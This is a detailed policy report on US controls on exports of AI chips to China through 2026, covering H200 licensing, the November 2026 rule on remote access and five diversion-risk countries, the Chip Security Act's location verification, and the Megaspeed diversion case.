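On May 13, 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. BIS said the foreign direct product rule likely covers these chips because Huawei probably used American software or equipment to produce them. Since Huawei is on the Entity List, making them probably required a license that nobody had, and anyone who knowingly uses one may be violating General Prohibition 10. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then softened the wording to a warning about risk.

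China's commerce ministry replied that companies helping to enforce the American guidance might break Chinese law. The guidance could have little effect on a data center in Guizhou that has no American business. It matters more to a bank or cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf that also needs Nvidia chips and access to dollars. It will therefore probably keep Ascend chips mostly inside China, where Beijing also wants them.

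### How many H200s China received

Deliveries were slow to begin. On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by August. By November, several large internet companies had about that many each. Ten thousand H200s need roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized data center uses and far less than the largest AI sites use.

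The American licenses allowed much more. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Ten such allowances would total a million H200s, twenty times the basic quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Poland for three years.

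Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue that quarter. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume.

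Neither government has published a count of the chips delivered, and the largest reported figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an American license can cover chips stored there. But Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales would come to only $4,000 per chip. Chinese companies have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which have a list price of nearly $12,000. If an H200 costs at least that much, $2.4 billion would buy at most about 200,000. Either the stock includes many chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as licensed sales, or the estimate is too high. The better-supported figure for chips in use on the mainland is in the tens of thousands.

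### Dependence or help

Kessler defended the policy in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump giving American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as his reasons. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, had argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips rests on software as well as hardware, because engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. Each sale Nvidia makes also denies Huawei revenue that could fund its next design.

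Opponents of the sales want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power now, while the United States is ahead, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the subject when he met Xi Jinping in September. A delivered chip cannot be recalled, which supports the opponents' case. If the two countries went to war over Taiwan, Washington could stop new sales, but the H200s already in Chinese data centers would keep working for years.

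China's behavior partly supports each side. Chinese officials seem to take the risk of depending on American technology seriously, but demand for American chips has continued despite their restrictions. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. The orders for RTX Pro cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price, suggest that Chinese companies will keep buying from Nvidia where they can.

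But China's dependence on American chips is useful to Washington only if Beijing lets it grow, and Beijing designed its import policy to prevent that. Beijing allows H200 imports for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves as much inference as it can for Chinese suppliers. China gets help with its hardest problem while Huawei keeps a protected market. This supports the opponents' view of the American sales policy as written, although tens of thousands of chips are too few to have changed the balance much in either direction.

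## The November 2026 rule on remote access and five diversion-risk countries

By 2026, a Chinese company had little chance of legally buying H100s outside China, but it could rent any number of them there. The headquarters test covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) dates that test to November 2023. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, however, renting out computing power was not an export.

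BIS narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026 with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, wherever those data centers are. It also requires a license for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them.

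### How the rule reaches rented chips

The rule's license requirement still applies to hardware, so accounts that describe the rule as treating remote access as an export are not quite right. Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without fully reversing it. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if it knows that a data center will use them to supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

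This can apply to a chip that never leaves its rack, because the EAR treat a new use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. Suppose a data center in Osaka imports 2,000 H100s for a Japanese drug company and six months later leases 1,000 of them to Tencent to train a language model. The operator needs a license before the lease begins. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the holder of the chips played no part in the original export, so an operator that bought them secondhand also needs a license.

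The EAR normally does not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, known as the *de minimis* level. The rule sets no such level, so American chips remain subject to the requirement even when they are built into a foreign server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the control covers data centers "wherever located". The list of countries under US arms embargoes applies to where the customer has its headquarters, so a data center in Osaka or Frankfurt is covered if it has a large enough Chinese customer. Some press reports got this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the new restrictions as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries, but chips for those countries already needed a license.

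The rule's design leaves one large exception. A chip that goes from a warehouse in California to a data center in Virginia is never exported, so the new control does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting it. For such a company, the rule makes American sites more attractive than foreign ones.

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself, whether or not hardware is shipped. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House passed the act by 369 votes to 22. The Senate does not appear to have passed it, and it is not among the three chip bills in the House's defense bill of December 2026.

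### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. With the H100's TPP of 15,824, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

An operator can therefore rent up to 758 H100s to a Chinese company without triggering the control. The limit is the same for H200s. Each processor in Nvidia's newer GB300 systems has a TPP of about 60,000, so the limit for those is about 200 processors, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks.

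This is a small amount of compute for a data center. The 758 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order more than twice as many each year without a license. But it is enough to train a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours. On 758 H800s, that would have taken about five months. A laboratory training a much larger model would have to exceed the threshold or wait years.

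Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among "linked data centers", because the rule adds these sites together. Sites are linked if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, so that each site supplies it with 7.9 million TPP. Each site is below the threshold if the three run separately, but if they are linked, the total is 23.7 million and the operator needs a license.

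Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in the public comments, due by January 19, 2027.

The test for linked sites probably restricts training more than inference, although the control covers both. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so separate blocks of 700 are a poor substitute for one cluster. Answering users' questions with a finished model is much easier to divide among unconnected sites. That fits a forecast by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and keep running their models abroad.

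### Existing customers and the February deadline

Operators already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license to continue. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because the chips had already been delivered and the leases had already begun, so it is less clear that a new transfer has taken place. The threat matters mainly to operators that expect to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

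The deadline replaces some of the reassurance that BIS gave data center operators in May 2026. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the May guidance told "bona fide operators" that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice", but did not define the term. The November rule also includes statements about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote customers, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". An operator that followed the 2009 opinion in good faith may therefore have to defend the legality of its earlier deployments as well as apply for authorization for future ones.

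BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, but it still presumes denial for chips that a Chinese company would own outside China. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100s in Johor therefore has a better chance if a Malaysian operator owns them and rents them out. BIS may prefer this arrangement because the operator can cut off a tenant, whereas a chip that the company owns is hard to take back.

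### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators do not need a license under this control for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products a shopper sees or which video plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

The exemption could matter a great deal in Malaysia, where CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity. If H100s filled all of it, ByteDance would have nearly 600 times the threshold. It would not need a license for the chips that select TikTok videos, but it would need one to train a large language model on the rest.

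The same chips can run recommendation systems and train language models, which makes it difficult to verify how a tenant uses them. A data center operator can see how much power a tenant draws and how much data it moves, but may not know what the tenant's programs do. A contract can restrict the use to recommendations, and the operator can ask for audits, but neither would reliably reveal that a tenant had switched some of its servers to training a language model overnight.

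### Licenses for five countries

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is based on destination and applies to any number of chips. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion." Singapore's place in Group A:6 previously helped keep it outside the destination-based requirement, but it no longer does.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore fill a data center in Johor with H100s without a license for the destination, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German company would need one to do the same next door. The exemption does not cover the control on Chinese customers, so Microsoft would still need a license to rent 1,000 of those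 H100s to Tencent for training.

To back the requirement, BIS warned governments that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, lower its status in the export control system or require new licenses for chips. The United States may also add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List.

The rule makes it harder to replace imported chips with ones designed locally. It gives designers in countries that face a license requirement fewer ways to show a contract manufacturer that their advanced chips fall outside the strictest AI chip entry. Without this restriction, a Malaysian design company could have ordered AI chips from TSMC with less scrutiny than a Malaysian data center would face when importing Nvidia chips.

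### Choosing a site and its customers

The two requirements give an operator different incentives. The table's assumptions are that the chips are H100s and that Chinese customers use them for something other than recommendations.

| Operator and site | Largest Chinese customer | License for the destination? | License for the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | None | No, but monthly reports | No |
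| American company in Malaysia | 1,000 H100s | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | None | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan | 500 H100s | No | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |

A Japanese company without Chinese customers can avoid licensing by building in Osaka instead of Johor. A company that depends on leasing to a large Chinese laboratory can't avoid it by moving to another foreign country, so it must get a license, reduce the lease or find other tenants. An American company has less reason to leave Johor, and may gain business there while its competitors wait for licenses.

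The rule could also send some foreign operators toward the Gulf. Going by the lists alone, with the UAE out of Group D, a Japanese company now needs a license to import H100s into Singapore but not into Abu Dhabi. This difference reflects BIS's judgment that the risk of diversion is higher in Singapore. It does not take into account that Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian missiles.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule. This suggests that customers took the rule seriously within about two weeks. The figure does not show how much compute will move, since a delayed contract may resume once a license arrives.

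### Responses in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore offered to cooperate and defended its reputation. The government said in a statement on November 16 that it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further, saying Singapore could help the United States check how companies there use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

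Malaysia has more data center investment at stake. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators on November 18 to comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and what they mean for data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The next day, a deputy minister said Malaysia would review chip shipments for illegal reexports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

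Malaysia already had its own rule against diversion. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. A company that knows or suspects a shipment will break the rules must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. The permit covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, so it doesn't give officials a full record of the chips that arrive and stay.

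Johari complained about this in parliament on December 1. He asked how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and requested a list of importers. The list would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia had also told the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to do business with Megaspeed or six of its affiliates. Washington suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China.

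The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not accept it for companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) describes this as part of continuing negotiations. The condition concerns chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November license requirement mostly affects data centers that import chips. By December 6, Anwar was calling the US export restrictions worrying but under control, and had asked two ministers to assess their impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

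### Disputes over the rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule as well as ordered it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations objected, telling Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Outside authorship does not by itself make the rule invalid, since Commerce issued it under its own legal authority. The practical concern is that BIS, which has the specialists who know how exporters read these regulations, will have to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted.

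The government also skipped the usual round of comments before the rule took effect. BIS argued in 2022 that delay encourages stockpiling, and the same reasoning applies to leases. The drawback is that operators have to comply with the threshold while they are still telling BIS what is wrong with it.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about enforcement capacity, compliance costs and the choice of countries. The United States relies on companies for much of the enforcement. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and exporters must report shipments to American companies in the five countries. These requirements help with honest operators but do much less against a tenant that hides its Chinese parent behind several shell companies. Johari's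 request shows that even a cooperative government may lack basic records. Singapore's offer to help with checks is probably more useful to BIS than another certification.

Complying with the rule costs some companies more than others. BIS exempted recommender systems, customers below the threshold, and American companies in the five countries. It also gave some shipments already on their way until December 21 to arrive. A small Malaysian operator with only local customers does not benefit from the American exemption and must still apply for a license. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance and support for such companies. The $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled business is a weaker argument against the rule than these uneven costs, because the rule was meant to stop some of that business.

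The Megaspeed case is the best public support for the choice of countries. Washington blacklisted affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, equivalent to about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. The estimate supports controls on diversion in general, but it does not explain why Brazil is on the list.

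The Secretary of Commerce may add a country to the list without another full rulemaking, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This would let the US government respond quickly if smugglers changed their routes. The stated ground for adding a country is the risk of diversion, so missile strikes on its data centers would not be enough to qualify it.

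## Checking where chips are after delivery

An export license specifies where a chip may go, but BIS depends mainly on the exporter and the data center to report whether it stays there after delivery. Even in the five diversion-risk countries, a license doesn't show that the chips are still in place a year later. Congress is close to requiring some form of proof through the Chip Security Act.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

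Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The original text, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. A looser redraft followed in July. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered a choice of mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site the US government approved
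- periodic certifications by an American company that it can account for all its chips and still securely controls them
- "ping-based" verification, in which a trusted "landmark" server contacts the chip over a network
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce accepts

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that kept this choice. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one mechanism is enough and that Commerce decides which. The bill, which the press usually describes as chip tracking, could therefore lead to an inspection program in which no chip sends a location signal. The March version also gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days. It covers chips being exported or transferred, so a chip already running in Johor appears to fall outside it until it moves or changes hands.

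The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, describes two further duties. Chipmakers would have to report when chips may have been diverted to restricted buyers, and Commerce would have to study additional security methods. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give Commerce 210 days to report to Congress, after consulting specialists in hardware security, privacy and export compliance.

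The bill reached the final stage of negotiations in December 2026 as part of the annual defense bill. According to Faisal, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Politico report that he approved it on December 3. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law. If the one-year deadline survived the negotiations, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose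 the requirement.

### Timing a reply from the chip

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip. A landmark server at a known address sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The signature identifies the chip that replied, and because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signature.

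Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the formula halves the time:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within ½ × 10 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers of the server. Light travels about 50% faster in air or a vacuum than in fiber, so the limit for any kind of link would be 1,500 kilometers.

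The table applies the fiber formula to a landmark server in Singapore.

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Places the result excludes | Places it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, all of China | Singapore, Johor |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Bangkok, all of China | Singapore, Johor, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Shanghai, Beijing | All of Southeast Asia's main data center sites, Guangzhou |

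The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is not in China, which is what BIS most wants to know. But it can't show whether a chip licensed for Singapore has moved to Jakarta.

The bound is coarse because distance is only one cause of delay. Cables follow coasts and roads, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. All of these make a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near, but a chip in Johor on a congested network can take as long to reply as one in Guangzhou. More servers help because the chip must lie within every server's circle, but a busy network widens all the circles at once.

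Even a perfect measurement would show only where a working, connected chip is, not who owns or rents it. A Chinese company training a model on 10,000 H100s in Johor could violate the November 2026 rule even if every chip passed a location check.

### Supporters and opponents

In December 2025 Nvidia described software for monitoring chips in data centers. It can estimate a chip's location from the time the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Customers decide whether to install the software, so it is useful to operators that want to prove their honesty but much less useful for checking on operators that don't.

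The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it, but Nvidia's own software makes Foster's account plausible. It is still uncertain whether the method would work reliably for hundreds of thousands of chips behind many customers' firewalls, and a large public trial would settle that better than either side's assurances.

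Some of the bill's supporters would profit from it. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported that GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, endorsed it in a joint letter in June 2026. According to a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), the companies acknowledged their interest and argued that better verification would bring chipmakers faster export approvals and access to new markets. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper supporting the bill, argues that Washington should verify where chips go instead of trusting that they arrive.

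Opponents fear lost exports and weaker security. For the first concern, they can point to July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, and cited American calls for tracking. On security, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could create new vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on the chips. The risk depends on the design, since a function that only signs a number gives an attacker less to exploit than one that can also install updates or shut the chip down. But any software that answers outside messages can contain flaws. Some government and bank data centers permit no outside connections, so inspection is more realistic for those sites.

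### Inspections, serial numbers and company reports

An inspector can learn things that no network signal contains, such as who runs the building and whether the chips are in use or in boxes. Inspectors also don't need to look at every chip. Suppose a data center should hold 10,000 chips and 5% are missing. If inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the sales records, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is:

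1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, inspectors who check 59 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. A small team could do that in a day or two, although opening servers to read the numbers would interrupt customers' work.

The calculation assumes that the operator can't prepare for the visit. Rehman objects that the March 2026 version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, as inspections of nuclear sites can be. An operator that knew the date months ahead would have time to fill the gaps in its racks. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, since the bill lets it choose the mechanism.

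BIS already does its own inspections, called end-use checks, before it approves a license or after goods arrive. The main constraint is staff. In 2024 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and a single officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia, where Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. These officers check every kind of controlled good, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and need the host government's cooperation.

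| Check | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network delay | A working chip is within a certain distance of a server | Needs a connection and is silent about owners and users |
| Serial-number audit | Particular chips were on site that day | Depends on surprise |
| BIS end-use check | The chips are there, and who runs the site | Very few officers |
| Company certification or customer report | The company's own account of all its chips | Depends on honesty |
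| Customs and electricity records | Roughly how many chips arrived, and how many could be running | Do not identify individual chips |

Customer reports are the cheapest of these checks and cover the most chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies heavily on them in the November rule. They work best when inspections or customs records can reveal false reports.

Host governments could supply such records, but in Southeast Asia they have struggled to. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia had formed a task force. More than a year and a half later, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking for the importers' names. Also in March 2025, the Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said his government did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination of servers that had gone there from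 Singapore and probably contained Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). A fast reply from any server that was switched on to a landmark server in Singapore would have answered that question for that server.

### The scale of diversion

Nobody has a count of the restricted chips in China, so estimates rely on trade data, industry contacts and court cases. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. SemiAnalysis' more recent estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, or about a million H100s, is several times higher. It covers all restricted chips that have reached China instead of one year's, and it includes more of the period when Chinese demand was growing fastest. This wide range is a reason for better checks, because Washington can't easily tell whether a new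 rule is working without knowing how many chips were getting through before.

Prosecutions provide firmer evidence about fewer chips, though the charges are allegations until a court rules on them. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations by November 16, 2026, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In the largest publicly known case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that amount would buy about 67,000 chips, or 7% of SemiAnalysis' total.

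Such cases have also pressured American suppliers to examine their own sales. Fortune (2026) reported that the server maker Supermicro began an internal review of its trade compliance in the spring of 2026, after an arrest over Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become less dismissive of chip smuggling. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On December 1, 2026, shortly after returning to the job, he told congressional investigators that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), an account by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority.

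### What is known about Megaspeed

Establishing what happened to a large stock of chips can take a long time, as in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to the joint statement from Commerce and Justice, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

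The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry and that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia were public as of November 11. Singapore and the United States were both still investigating later that month, when Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) described the effects of the listing.

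BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on November 23 because of a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion or would be. Exports of any American goods to them now face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that diversion took place. BIS needs much less evidence to add a company to the list than prosecutors need to convict one.

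The main evidence of a problem is that Megaspeed appears to have imported far more Blackwell chips than Nvidia's staff saw in its data centers. Crypto News Navigator, a minor outlet citing Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, put Megaspeed's imports between 2023 and November 2025 at 136,000 Nvidia processors worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half of these, or at least 68,000, were Blackwell chips, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them on their visits. An Nvidia official said that Nvidia had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored chips made up the difference. Running all 136,000 processors would take at least 190 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, so electricity records could show whether Megaspeed's sites ever used most of them, but not whether the rest were in storage or in China.

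The customs records also show a batch arriving around November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Earlier orders or purchases through server makers could explain this. If the records are right, a supplier's blacklist is not enough to stop deliveries.

A separate allegation concerns who owns Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware summarizes press reports of nearly empty offices and of records linking the company to shell companies run from Shanghai. Nvidia says its checks found a legally qualified buyer with an owner based outside China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, the headquarters test would have required a license for its AI chips even if they had all stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia, so checking their location could not reveal this kind of violation.

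Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", and The Straits Times reports that Alice Huang left in August 2025. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Her undisclosed relationship with Jensen Huang, described in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), drew attention to the case and helped the chip bills in Congress. Jensen Huang maintains that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the House Foreign Affairs Committee says he could not recall what checks Nvidia had made or how many chips it had sold to Megaspeed, so his assurance adds little to the evidence.

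### After an attack or an occupation

Lawmakers wrote the Chip Security Act to catch smugglers, but its checks could also help a government work out what it had lost in a war. Suppose a missile hits a data center in Abu Dhabi that holds 10,000 H100s. A current list of serial numbers would immediately show how much compute was at stake, about 158 million TPP. If landmark servers regularly timed the chips' responses, the government would also know how many were working just before the strike.

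If 6,000 of the chips respond promptly the next morning, those chips survived and are still in the area. The other 4,000 may be wreckage, or they may have lost power or their network connection. A cut cable alone could stop the whole site from responding. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026 make this a practical problem. Satellite images can show a hole in the roof but not what is left in the racks, so someone has to enter the building and match the remains to serial numbers. During a war that could take months, and the government could not rule out theft until it was done.

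An occupation could be harder to detect from the signals, because network delay only reveals whether a chip has moved. If an army captures a data center and keeps it running, the chips respond from the same place and as quickly as before. Company certification would be more informative, because the July 2025 draft tied it to an American company's "continuous" control of its chips. A company whose staff had fled could not honestly certify that, even if all its chips still responded.

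An occupying army might also move the chips to its own country. Iran's coast is little more than 200 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a landmark server in Abu Dhabi would need a chip's reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Iran. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so a server on Taiwan's side would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the Chinese mainland. Only a server close to the data center can get replies that fast, and an attack could destroy it too. A server in Riyadh would be safer from a strike on Abu Dhabi, but the cities are almost 800 kilometers apart, and a circle with that radius around Riyadh includes part of Iran.

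If an army seized chips and ran them offline, they would not respond to a location check, and nobody could tell remotely whether they had been seized or destroyed. The bill's duty to report possible diversion would probably cover chips that a Chinese or Iranian army seized, but it does not clearly cover chips that a missile destroyed. A government that wanted a full account of its losses would have to require one separately, for example as a condition of the export license.

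## Pax Silica and other supply agreements between governments

An export license covers one company's shipments, but a promise between governments about AI hardware can affect thousands of shipments, for instance by determining whose license applications are reviewed first or which sales a partner's customs officers will stop. The United States has obtained many such promises since 2025. Some state shared aims, while others specify a quantity of chips.

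### The text of the Pax Silica Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from mines to data centers. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. He signed its founding declaration on December 12, 2025, with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. India signed in February, and Bhandari (2026) writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the surprising part was how quickly it did so. Ten more countries joined in one week in June (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). The European Commission announced on June 25 that it had also signed (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

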